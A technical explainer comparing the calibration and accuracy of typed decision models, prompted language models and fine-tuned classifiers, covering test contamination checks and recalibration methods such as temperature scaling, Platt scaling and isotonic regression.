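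With a single Noul, Jev's probabilities of yes were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 when the answer was yes in 51.8% of cases. On a small set of attempts to hijack a model through its input, Jev ranked the cases very well, with an AUROC of 0.982. But it gave half of the attacks a probability below 0.5, so it missed them at a threshold of 0.5.

When a request contained a Noul for each of many labels, Jev instead overstated the probability of yes. Its average was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. At those rates, Jev's probabilities for 28 possible emotions would add up to about six labels per comment, when only about one applies. Deußer and colleagues attribute this to Jev answering each question separately. It judges whether a comment expresses grief without the information that only one or two of the 28 emotions usually apply. Both open models also answered each question separately,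 and they overstated yes too.

Jev's average ECE of 0.074 is almost the same as Qwen's 0.075, in large part because of one dataset. The task in that dataset is to decide whether clauses in German consumer contracts are void, and 4.9% of them are. Jev's ECE there was 0.264 and Qwen's was 0.070, but Qwen never gave a clause a probability above 0.5, so with the usual threshold it found no void clauses. Without this dataset, the averages would be 0.068 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. Jev had the lower ECE on 19 of the 33 datasets and Qwen on 12.

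Jev's confidence was useful for choosing which cases to automate. When classifying bank customers' questions into 77 possible intents, Jev was 79.7% accurate overall and 96.3% accurate on the half it was more confident about. Qwen was 94.5% accurate on its own more confident half. On Score questions about how similar two sentences are, Jev's average levels closely followed human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For ratings of chatbot replies, the correlation was only between 0.28 and 0.56. Qwen did slightly better than Jev on most of the Score questions.

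Deußer and colleagues also had Jev choose every step in several text games. Jev completed 35% of 134 household tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and often repeated actions that had no effect.

### Had Jev seen the test questions?

Deußer and colleagues were suspicious of Jev's results on the MMLU exam. Jev scored 94.3% in subjects that require calculation and 91.3% in the others, even though TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses and Jev writes no intermediate steps. Qwen and Gemma scored clearly lower in the calculation subjects, with Qwen getting 74.7% in them and 83.0% in the rest. On a comparable Chinese exam, all three models scored lower in the calculation subjects.

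Jev's training data may have included MMLU questions. To test this, Deußer and colleagues moved every answer to a different letter. Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%, so it hadn't memorised the letters. When they removed the question and left only the four options, accuracy fell to 31.5%, so Jev couldn't identify the answer from the options alone. Neither test rules out that Jev had memorised whole questions with their answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would be a better test, but they haven't done it. They consider exposure in training the most plausible explanation for Jev's accuracy.

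An experiment by Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, adds to the doubt. They gave Jev 100 divisions and asked for the nearest whole number. Jev was exactly right in 44% of cases and within one in 97%. They deliberately chose divisions with results close to a rounding boundary, which made the task harder. Even so, a model that often misses the last digit of a quotient is unlikely to have worked out 96% of the answers in college mathematics in one step. If Jev had already seen the questions, its low ECE of 0.025 on MMLU is also weak evidence of good calibration on new questions.

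### Tests where the true probability is known

Ordinary datasets record only which answer was right, so they can't show whether a probability such as 0.36 was correct for a particular case. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) introduced Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset in which the correct probability follows from the state. It has 365 items based on 92 problems. Some give the probability directly, while others give counts or require Bayes' rule, and many problems appear in several forms, such as a table and a paragraph.

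Porcedda asked about each item ten times with each type of question and averaged the results. If p̂ is this average and p* is the true probability, the score is

overlap = 1 − |p̂ − p*|

The mean overlap was 0.918 for Noul, 0.886 for Score and 0.764 for Choice, so the Choice probabilities were off by an average of 0.24. The options in the Choice questions were "True" and "False", and Jev gave too much probability to "True", especially when the correct probability was above 0.5. So the same model, given the same facts, returned quite different probabilities depending on the type of question.

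Porcedda's explanation is that Jev internally divides the probability among true, false and uncertain, and that a Choice drops the uncertain part and rescales the rest. Let μ be the average level from the Score question, on a scale from 0 to 1, which was close to the true probability. Porcedda assumes that the uncertain part is μ^α × (1 − μ)^β, so that

P_Choice(True) = μ / (1 − μ^α × (1 − μ)^β)

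The best fit has α = 0.53 and β = 1.01. With μ = 0.40, the uncertain part is 0.37 and the formula gives 0.63, which is above one half when it should be below. Reversing the formula raised the mean overlap of the Choice answers from 0.764 to 0.880.

The correction is useful, but it isn't strong evidence for a hidden "I don't know", because a preference for the word "True" combined with ordinary overconfidence would bend the curve in much the same way. Porcedda also reports a mean overlap of 0.931 when the uncertain part is kept, but this measures the distance to an interval with an average width of 0.29, which is an easier target.

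Duan and colleagues found an even larger error in Choice questions with four options. In 100 of their items, the state gave only the information needed to work out how common each of four labels was. The most common label had an average true probability of 35.6%. Jev picked it every time but gave it an average probability of 89.35%. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote its probabilities for these items as text without reasoning first, it was off by only about 3 points on the most common label. In another 100 harder items, which required Bayes' rule, Jev picked the most likely label 67 times.

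Jev did much better on ordinary questions from the same paper's benchmark, JEVal, which has 11,257 questions from 36 datasets in English and Chinese. On the Choice and Noul questions, Jev had an accuracy of 78.4% and an ECE of 0.053. The two results are compatible because benchmark questions usually have one answer that a well-informed reader could identify. High probabilities are therefore often justified, and few of the questions test whether a model can return 0.36 when 0.36 is correct.

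The wording of a Choice may explain part of the error. If a question amounts to "Which label is most likely?", the most common label is certainly the right answer, and 0.89 isn't too high. A program that needs the chance of each outcome may do better with a Noul for each one, because Noul came much closer in Porcedda's test. The results also limit one possible reply to Molas, that a company could include its own fraud rate in the state, because a Choice may not give that number its proper weight.

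### Does an ordinary language model already do this?

Duan and colleagues argue that a language model "already contains a decision model" and that reading out the option probabilities is enough to use it. Without any training, their readout of Qwen3.8-27B came within a few points of Jev's accuracy. Deußer and colleagues' results for the same model support this conclusion, as do those of Rafe and Das, who read Qwen3.6-27B through its option codes. Qwen3.6-27B was right in 73.3% of workflow decisions and 91.2% of intent decisions, compared with 73.2% and 91.3% for Jev.

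How the probabilities are obtained also affects comparisons of calibration. On JEVal, Jev and three open decision models had a lower ECE than all the general language models, including GPT-6 Luna, but the language models had to write their probabilities as text. Qwen3.8-27B had an ECE of 0.170 on JEVal with this method. It averaged 0.075 in tests by Deußer and colleagues, who read the probabilities it assigned to the options. The datasets differ, so the method may not explain the whole gap, but JEVal's comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the method.

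The main reply is that training on decisions does improve a model of a given size. Rafe and Das compared open decision models with the models they started from, reading the latter through their option codes:

| | Workflow decisions | 150 intents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base, untrained readout | 56.2% | 72.8% |
| Kev-9B, trained from it | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| Gain of Nimble-9B over Qwen3.5-9B | 6.9 points | 7.8 points |

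Kev-9B came close to the untrained readout of a model three times its size on the workflow decisions, but not on the intents. Training made no significant difference to accuracy on two harder tasks, predicting whether a discussion will turn hostile and whether a speaker holds power. It didn't reliably improve calibration either. Compared with their starting models, all the trained models were better calibrated on the workflow decisions but worse calibrated when predicting hostility.

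Duan and colleagues also trained their own decision models, called SII-Decision, without using any correct answers. For each of 39,279 questions, the 27-billion-parameter version worked as follows:

1. The original model reasons about the question twice.
2. The software reads the option probabilities at the end of each piece of reasoning and averages the two sets.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it returns this average immediately, without reasoning, while a penalty keeps it close to its original probabilities.

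Yaldiz and colleagues found that the probabilities at the end of a single piece of reasoning are usually close to 0 or 1. If 60% of the reasoning on a certain kind of ticket ends in "billing", the target for a single ticket will be about 1, 0.5 or 0. Over many such tickets, the targets average 0.6, and training with cross-entropy moves the model towards that value. The trained model is calibrated to the extent that answers reached by 60% of the reasoning are correct 60% of the time, and likewise for other percentages.

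On JEVal, SII-Decision-27B had an accuracy of 79.2% and an ECE of 0.015, the lowest of the 25 configurations that Duan and colleagues tested, even though it had learned only from its own reasoning. On newly written questions, it was about seven points more accurate than the untrained readout. Its averages were less reliable. When an earlier version simulated about 330,000 voters in the 2024 US presidential election, it predicted the winner in 47 of 51 states, but its vote-share errors were about twice those of an older simulation with GPT-4o-mini.

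The training helped most on tasks where reasoning mainly involves comparing the options, such as recognising intents or emotions. On difficult science questions and other tasks that need intermediate results, it recovered at most a quarter of the gain Qwen3.8-27B gets from reasoning before it answers.

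## How do temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression work?

Recalibration leaves a trained model unchanged and adds a small function g, which maps the model's probability p to a corrected probability g(p). The program then compares g(p), instead of p, with its threshold. Because g uses only the model's output, it works for a fine-tuned classifier, a prompted LLM or a typed decision model behind an API.

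A team fits g on labelled cases that the model didn't train on, because a model already looks calibrated on its own training data. A team with few labels can use cross-validation. It splits the labelled cases into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, records its predictions on the fifth, and repeats this until every case has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. It then fits g on those predictions. A team using a prompted LLM or a typed decision model hasn't trained anything, so it can use all its labels to fit g.

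### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them further apart. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

The team picks the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out labels. The earlier classifier is right on 90% of new invoices but, with a lead of 4 logits, has a confidence of 0.98. Its log loss is lowest when the lead divided by T equals ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, which gives a T of 1.82 and a confidence of 0.90. If longer training had increased the lead to 8 without changing any answers, T would be 3.64 and the confidence would again be 0.90, so a temperature can completely correct this simple form of overconfidence.

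In practice the lead varies from case to case, so software has to search for T. Rafe and Das try 120 values between 0.2 and 20. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, searches for 1/T instead. The log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so it has no false minima, and the software can repeatedly halve the interval that contains the lowest point. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested a well-known implementation of temperature scaling and found that its search often failed to converge, and that it made the average log loss worse than no correction. The implementation's developers have since fixed the problem.

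Temperature scaling doesn't need the logits. If S is the sum of the exponentials, then p_k = exp(z_k) / S, and raising this to the power 1/T gives exp(z_k / T) / S^(1/T). The denominator is the same for every option, so it disappears when the results are rescaled to add up to one:

p_k(T) = p_k^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

When T is 2, the program takes the square roots of the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which are 0.949, 0.283 and 0.141. It then divides each by their sum, 1.373, and gets 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

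Rafe and Das prove a general version of this identity. To change the temperature from T to T′, the program raises each probability to the power T/T′ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Kev-9B has a stored temperature of 2.30, so raising its returned probabilities to the power 2.30 and rescaling them recovers its probabilities at temperature 1. Jev's temperature isn't public, but a team can still fit another one on top of it because successive temperatures multiply.

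Using probabilities instead of logits loses a little information in theory, since very confident predictions can round to exactly 0 or 1. Berta and colleagues never found probabilities significantly worse than logits in tests on image classifiers. Jev's rounding to two decimals is a bigger problem, because temperature scaling can't change a probability of exactly 0. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that the correct intent had a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of messages.

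Software therefore replaces zeros with a small positive number before fitting, but the number chosen affects the fitted temperature. At T = 1, a correct option set to 10^−38 adds about 87 to the total log loss, while one set to 0.0025 adds 6. With the smaller number, a few such cases can dominate the fit and push T far too high. But 0.0025 may be too large for a long list of options, because replacing 70 zeros with it would add 0.175 to the total probability.

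Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options within a case. It can change which of two cases has the higher confidence, but only if there are more than two options. Suppose one ticket has probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0, and another has 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14. At a T of 2, their top probabilities become 0.60 and 0.53, so the first ticket now has the higher confidence. A program that sends its lowest-confidence cases to a person may therefore send different cases after scaling.

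### Platt scaling

In 1999 John Platt proposed a way to get probabilities from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that returns a score instead of a probability. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores. For a model that already returns probabilities, the score is usually the log-odds:

g(p) = σ(a + b × logit(p)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Platt scaling fits the same regression that gives the calibration slope, but uses it to correct the predictions. The team chooses the intercept a and the slope b that minimize log loss. When a = 0, this is temperature scaling for two classes, with b = 1/T.

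The intercept matters for the earlier model B, which gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 where the observed rates are 0.05 and 0.80. Both probabilities are too high, but temperature scaling can only move both towards 0.5 or both away from it. The best T is 0.90, which changes them to 0.08 and 0.92 and so moves the second further from its observed rate. Platt scaling, with an intercept of −0.78 and a slope of 0.99, gives exactly 0.05 and 0.80. Temperature scaling lowers the log loss from 0.281 to 0.279, while Platt scaling lowers it to 0.259.

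Islam cites a separate audit in which Rafe and Das tested Jev on Texas police crash reports. They found a calibration slope of 1.63, which means Jev's probabilities were not extreme enough. Either Platt scaling or isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069.

If the scores separate the two classes perfectly in a small sample, the log loss keeps falling as the slope grows, so no finite slope minimises it. Platt prevented this by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and 1 / (N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. For 10 fraudulent and 90 genuine invoices, the new targets are 0.917 and 0.011.

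Some software applies the logistic curve to the probability itself, as σ(a + b × p). This version distorts probabilities that are already calibrated, because no choice of a and b makes the curve equal to p everywhere. In one test by Berta and colleagues on 104 two-class tabular datasets, it made the models worse. The version based on log-odds was among the best methods across all their two-class tests.

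A logistic curve in the log-odds is exactly right if the log-odds of frauds and of genuine invoices both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the spreads differ, the correct curve also has a term in the square of the log-odds. Berta and colleagues derive this result in their paper on structured scaling and use it to propose quadratic scaling, which has three parameters. Beta calibration also has three:

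g(p) = σ(a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c)

When p is near 0, ln(1 − p) is almost 0, so a affects the result much more than b does. The reverse is true when p is near 1. Beta calibration can therefore correct low probabilities strongly and high ones only a little. With a = b it becomes Platt scaling, and with a = b = 1 and c = 0 it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any shape, as long as a case with a higher score never gets a lower corrected probability. Among the corrections that meet this condition, it picks the one with the lowest squared error on the labelled cases. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this correction by sorting the cases by score and averaging neighbours whose values are in the wrong order.

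For example, eight invoices might have scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. Their labels are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means fraud.

1. The first two labels, 0 and 1, are in order.
2. The third label, 0, is lower than the 1 before it. The algorithm pools the two and gives both their mean, 1/2.
3. The fourth label, 0, is lower than 1/2. It joins the block, whose mean falls to 1/3.
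4. The fifth and sixth labels are both 1, so they are in order.
5. The seventh label, 0, is lower than the sixth, and pooling them gives 1/2. This is lower than the fifth label, so the fifth joins as well, and the mean becomes 2/3.
6. The eighth label, 1, is in order.

The corrected values are 0, then 1/3 three times, then 2/3 three times, then 1. A new invoice with a score of 0.75 falls within the second block of three and gets 2/3.

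The number of steps in this staircase depends on the data, so the method has no fixed number of parameters. With enough labels, it can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but with few labels it fits chance variation, especially at the ends of the staircase. If the 30 invoices with the lowest scores contain no frauds, isotonic regression gives them all a fraud probability of 0. But even if the true fraud rate at these scores were 10%, a sample of 30 would contain no frauds about 4% of the time. A program that holds invoices with a fraud probability of 0.10 or more would pay them all, although the sample is too small to justify that. The log loss also becomes infinite if a later invoice with a corrected probability of 0 turns out to be fraudulent.

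The steps also create ties. The invoices with scores of 0.55 and 0.80 now have the same probability, so the AUROC can change, and a program has fewer thresholds to choose from. Centred isotonic regression places each block's mean at the block's average score and connects these points with straight lines. The two blocks of three have average scores of 0.30 and 0.683, so an invoice with a score of 0.60 gets 0.59 instead of 2/3.

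Venn–Abers calibration deals with the extreme values. It adds the new case to the labelled ones and runs isotonic regression twice, first with the new case labelled 0 and then with it labelled 1. If the results for the new case are p_0 and p_1, the corrected probability is

p_1 / (1 − p_0 + p_1)

For a ninth invoice with a score of 0.97, the label 1 gives a p_1 of 1. With the label 0, the algorithm pools the last five invoices, three of which are frauds, so p_0 is 0.6. The combined probability is 1 / 1.4, or 0.71, whereas ordinary isotonic regression would give 1 based on a single fraud.

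Histogram binning is a simpler method that divides the scores into perhaps ten bins and gives every case the observed frequency of the outcome in its bin. Because it estimates each bin separately, a higher score can end up with a lower probability by chance. Kumar and colleagues reduce this noise by fitting a Platt curve first and then binning its output.

### More than two options

With three or more options, a team can apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression to each option against all the others, then rescale the results to add up to one. Rescaling changes the corrected probabilities, and the damage can grow with the number of options. Berta and colleagues tried several such corrections on classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. All except Platt scaling made the classifiers worse, and Platt scaling still did less well than temperature scaling with a single temperature.

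Other methods correct all the options together. Per-class biases add a constant b_k to each option's logit, which is the same as multiplying its probability by a weight w_k = exp(b_k) and rescaling:

g(p)_k = w_k p_k / (w_1 p_1 + … + w_K p_K)

Suppose a support ticket has probabilities of 0.50 for billing, 0.40 for technical and 0.10 for account, and the model predicts technical too rarely. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the technical logit changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.52 and 0.08, so the ticket goes to the technical team instead of billing. Per-class biases can therefore improve accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do.

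Vector scaling also gives each option its own slope, so option k's corrected logit is a_k ln p_k + b_k. In matrix scaling, each option's corrected logit is a weighted sum of all the options' log-probabilities, plus a constant. A moderate probability for "refund" can therefore make "billing" more likely. Dirichlet calibration uses the same formula but penalises large constants and large weights on other options' log-probabilities.

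| Method | Free parameters for K options | With 150 options | Can it change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No |
| Per-class biases | K − 1 | 149 | Yes |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 300 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | 22,650 | Yes |

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, per-class biases fitted on 400 labelled examples raised the score of Jev, a typed decision model, from 54.3 to 60.0 on TB-Dense. The task is to classify how two events in a news text relate in time, and the score is micro-F1, a measure similar to accuracy. One of the six labels is "vague", and the annotators' rules for using it aren't clear from its name. A bias can correct how often the model picks such a label, but not which cases it picks it for. That may be why the corrected score was still below the 68.6 of a specialised trained method.

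The gain on TB-Dense has a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.9 points. Calibration gave a clear gain in ten of 13 such comparisons, and the change in the other three was compatible with zero. The paper also reports that a single temperature, again fitted on 400 items, cut the ECE from 0.206 to 0.048, but it doesn't name the test set in that sentence.

Most of the gain in score from calibration came from the first 100 labels. Calibration closed a median of 9% of the gap to the specialised methods with 50 labels, 22% with 100, 26% with 250 and 23% with 400, when the questions to Jev were fixed.

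### Correcting for a known change in base rates

A team that knows how the base rate has changed can correct for it without any new labelled cases. If frauds and genuine invoices each look the same as before, it can use Elkan's rule from the first section. With π for the share of frauds in the data behind the model, and π′ for the share among the invoices it now has to judge, the rule is

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

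Suppose a team trains its classifier on 1,000 frauds and 1,000 genuine invoices because a sample with natural proportions would contain too few frauds. In daily use, 2% of invoices are fraudulent. The base odds of fraud are therefore 1 in the training data and 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204, in daily use. An invoice with a fraud probability of 0.70 has odds of 2.33. The correction reduces these odds to 0.0476, which is a probability of 0.045. At the earlier threshold of 0.10, the program should pay this invoice, but the uncorrected 0.70 would lead it to hold the payment. The team could instead keep the uncorrected probabilities and raise the threshold from 0.10 to 0.84, which has the same effect.

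This correction adds a constant to the log-odds, so it is Platt scaling with a slope of 1. With more than two options, the program multiplies each probability by π′_k / π_k and rescales the results to sum to 1. This has the same form as per-class biases, but the team calculates the weights from known shares instead of fitting them.

The formula requires p to be calibrated at the old base rate, so any other recalibration has to come first. It also requires the old base rate, which a team can't look up for a prompted LLM or for Jev, so the team has to fit an intercept or biases on its own labels instead. Batch calibration estimates similar weights from unlabelled cases, but it can wrongly treat an answer that really is common as a bias.

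### Which method for how many labels?

The usual rule of thumb for choosing between Platt scaling and isotonic regression comes from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's 2005 comparison. According to the summary in *Probability calibration*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 labelled cases, but overfits with fewer. Platt scaling works best on small samples, or when the model is underconfident by a similar amount at both ends of the probability range.

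Fitting a temperature takes few labels. Islam fitted one to Jev's answers on some of the banking messages and measured the ECE on the rest, over 50 random splits. The median ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.059 with 50 labels, and to 0.058 with 400, because 50 labels were enough to bring the single parameter close to its best value. Some of the remaining 0.058 is probably due to the upward bias of ECE, and the rest is error that no temperature can remove.

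Berta and colleagues compare the methods on predictions for tabular data in their paper on structured scaling, with 2,184 experiments on two classes and 1,365 on more than two. The table gives the average change in each score, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Correction | Brier score, two classes | Log loss, two classes | Brier score, more classes | Log loss, more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
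| Temperature scaling | −0.0018 | −0.0142 | −0.0024 | −0.0116 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | −0.0026 | −0.0154 | | |
| Quadratic scaling | −0.0034 | −0.0181 | | |
| Vector scaling | | | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Matrix scaling | | | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration | | | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Structured matrix scaling | | | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.0025 | +0.0909 | −0.0026 | +0.1893 |

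Isotonic regression improves the Brier score about as much as Platt scaling does, but it assigns some outcomes a probability of zero, which makes the log loss much worse. Quadratic scaling did better than scaling with one or two parameters only when there were many labels, and with few labels all three did about equally well.

Ordinary matrix scaling overfits. On CIFAR-100, where it has 10,100 parameters, it raised the log loss of five image classifiers by 8 to 38, while temperature scaling lowered it for all five. Structured matrix scaling uses the same formula but applies a temperature first and then penalises every further change, more heavily when there are few labelled examples or many classes. It had the best average scores of all the multi-class methods, so having many parameters does no harm if the penalty is right.

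*CalArena* extends the comparison to nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranks methods by the change in Brier score, because a correction could otherwise rank well by giving every case the base rate. With two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration ranked highest. Isotonic regression and histogram binning scored well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling again ranked first, and neither plain matrix scaling nor Dirichlet calibration was much better than temperature scaling. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) describes temperature scaling as still a preferred method because of its results in top-label calibration. The two papers are largely compatible, because *CalArena* scores the probabilities of all the classes, and a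 program that uses only the top answer may not need more than temperature scaling.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 kinds of classifier on two-class tabular tasks and reached a partly different ranking. Venn–Abers calibration lowered the log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression slightly raised it. Platt scaling helped in only 49.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration. But in *CalArena*, Venn–Abers calibration hardly improved on the uncorrected models for tabular data. The choice of classifiers probably explains part of this difference. Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak ones such as naive Bayes, whose large errors leave more room for improvement and weigh heavily in an average of percentages.

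The strongest classifiers in the study seldom gained from any correction, and some got worse. This may be partly because fitting the correction used some of the data that would otherwise have trained the classifier. A prompted LLM or a typed decision model doesn't lose training data this way, but neither of the two large comparisons includes any language models, so their rankings may not hold for these models.

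With 50 to 100 labels, a team would do best to start with temperature scaling, or with Platt scaling if the model seems to consistently overstate or understate the probability of one class. Per-class biases are worth adding if the model picks some labels too often and each label has enough examples. Isotonic regression needs about 1,000 labels, and even then the centred or Venn–Abers version is safer for a program with a threshold near 0 or 1. At any sample size, the team should use cross-validated log loss to compare these methods with each other and with the uncorrected model.

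## Which option is more accurate and better calibrated on the same test items?

A classifier fine-tuned on a task's own labels is usually the most accurate of the three options, but no option is the best calibrated on every task. The most thorough evidence comes from Rafe and Das, who tested all three kinds of model on the same items. Many other comparisons combine results from different sources. For example, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares new results for typed decision models and language models with results for fine-tuned models from a 2023 paper.

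### How Rafe and Das set up the comparison

Rafe and Das tested Jev, seven open typed decision models and four open language models. Every model received the same case, question and option descriptions. The options had neutral codes such as o1 and o2, because a name like "billing" can sway a model whatever the description says. The items came from several datasets:

- Typed-decisions has 2,000 decisions about 400 invented cases in invoice processing, customer service, security incidents and the monitoring of AI agents. Each decision has between two and five options.
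- CLINC-150 supplied 600 requests to a virtual assistant, four for each of 150 intents.
- Banking77 supplied 616 questions from bank customers, eight for each of 77 intents.
- Four social-science tasks have about 500 items each. The model predicts whether a Wikipedia discussion will end in a personal attack, whether a participant holds power, which of six emotions a social media post expresses, and how polite a request is.
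- GoEmotions supplied 492 Reddit comments, again with six emotions, but with labels that several raters had agreed on.

For the trained option, Rafe and Das fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large separately on each dataset's training examples. As an alternative that needs less compute, they fitted a logistic regression to text embeddings, which are vectors from a small pretrained encoder that they left unchanged. They first removed any training text that matched a test item. They also included a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labels from the task. This DeBERTa model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it can score each option's description as a possible conclusion from the text.

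They compared up to three versions of each model's probabilities:

- The shipped probabilities are the ones the model or service returns, including the effect of any stored temperature.
- The raw probabilities are the same ones at a temperature of 1. Jev has no raw version because its temperature isn't public, and neither do probabilities that a language model writes as text.
- The rescaled probabilities have one further temperature, fitted on labelled cases outside the scored items. For typed-decisions, these were 300 cases from the training data. For the other datasets, Rafe and Das split the test items into five parts and scored each part with a temperature fitted on the other four.

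The rescaled version shows how much the models still differ in calibration after the same simple correction is applied to each. Accuracy is the same in all three versions.

### Accuracy with and without labels

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, based on stated probabilities for Gemma-4-31B and on the option-probability readout for the other two language models.

| | Typed-decisions | CLINC-150 | Banking77 | GoEmotions | Emotion in posts | Politeness | Personal attack | Power |
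|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on the task's labels* | | | | | | | | |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 79.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 75.6 | 93.8 | 72.9 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Embeddings with regression | 70.2 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 58.0 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| *Typed decision models* | | | | | | | | |
| Jev | 73.2 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 60.4 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Kev-9B | 71.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 59.4 |
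| Nimble-9B | 68.5 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 55.6 | 55.4 |
| decider-2b | 58.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 61.8 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 51.4 | 53.4 |
| *Prompted language models* | | | | | | | | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74.1 | 94.2 | 82.1 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 66.1 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.3 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 58.5 | 46.4 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 65.5 | 78.2 | 66.2 | 57.7 | 45.4 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 58.0 |
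| *Zero-shot classifier* | 41.1 | 50.7 | 68.3 | 49.0 | 65.1 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

The fine-tuned DeBERTa had the highest accuracy on every task except power. It led Jev by 6.1 points on typed-decisions, 4.0 on CLINC-150 and 12.8 on Banking77. Even the logistic regression beat Jev on both intent datasets, so most of the advantage there comes from the labels rather than from a large model.

The best prompted LLM, Gemma-4-31B, can come close to DeBERTa's accuracy without any labels. On CLINC-150, it got seven fewer of the 600 requests right than DeBERTa, a difference that isn't statistically significant, and it was significantly more accurate than Jev, by 2.8 points. But on Banking77 it trailed DeBERTa by almost 13 points. Results also vary a lot between language models. Mistral-Small-24B isn't much smaller than Gemma, but it was 16 points less accurate on CLINC-150.

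Reasoning before answering made little difference. When Qwen3.6-27B reasoned first, its accuracy was 72.1% on typed-decisions, 92.8% on CLINC-150 and 82.5% on Banking77. None of these results differed significantly from Jev's.

On two tasks, no model did well. Half of the Wikipedia discussions ended in a personal attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and no model exceeded 59.2%. Accuracy on power ranged from 48% to 63%. Labels didn't help much on either task, and DeBERTa's results did not differ significantly from Jev's. The early part of a discussion may not contain enough information to predict how it will end.

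### What the reference answers measure

DeBERTa's lead on typed-decisions is hard to interpret because the reference answers come from a fairly small language model. DeBERTa matches these answers more often than a new sample from that model does. It can do this because it trained on averages of several samples, so it can learn the model's most common answer, while a new sample is sometimes a less common one. The result shows that DeBERTa is good at imitating that model. A stronger language model that corrected one of the small model's mistakes would lose accuracy on this benchmark.

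The emotion labels for posts have a different problem, because they come from hashtags that people added to their own posts. DeBERTa led Jev by 43 points on these posts but by only 15 on GoEmotions, where raters agreed on the labels. The texts differ too, but much of the larger lead probably comes from DeBERTa learning which words tend to go with which hashtag. A company may want this kind of learning if its labels record its own policy. But if the labels are a poor substitute for what it wants to know, a fine-tuned classifier will reproduce their faults.

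### How exposure during training inflates scores

decider-2b's emotion result looks out of place in the table. The model has only about two billion parameters, yet it identified the emotion in 80.3% of posts, compared with 50.4% for Jev and 47.4% for Gemma. Its training data included the training split of the same emotion dataset.

The model had learned this dataset's labelling conventions rather than simply memorising the test posts. When Rafe and Das removed the 30 test posts whose text also occurred in the training part, its accuracy on the other 468 was still 80.3%. On GoEmotions, which it had not seen, its accuracy was 61.8%, not significantly different from Jev's 60.4%. Checking for duplicate test items would therefore not have revealed the problem, and the 80.3% would have misled a company choosing a model for its own emotion labels.

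Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, found a similar effect when two releases of Nimble-9B classified questions from the TREC dataset by the type of answer they ask for. They measured macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. The earlier release scored 0.872. The later release, whose training data included public TREC questions, scored 0.963, almost as high as a fine-tuned DeBERTa at 0.971.

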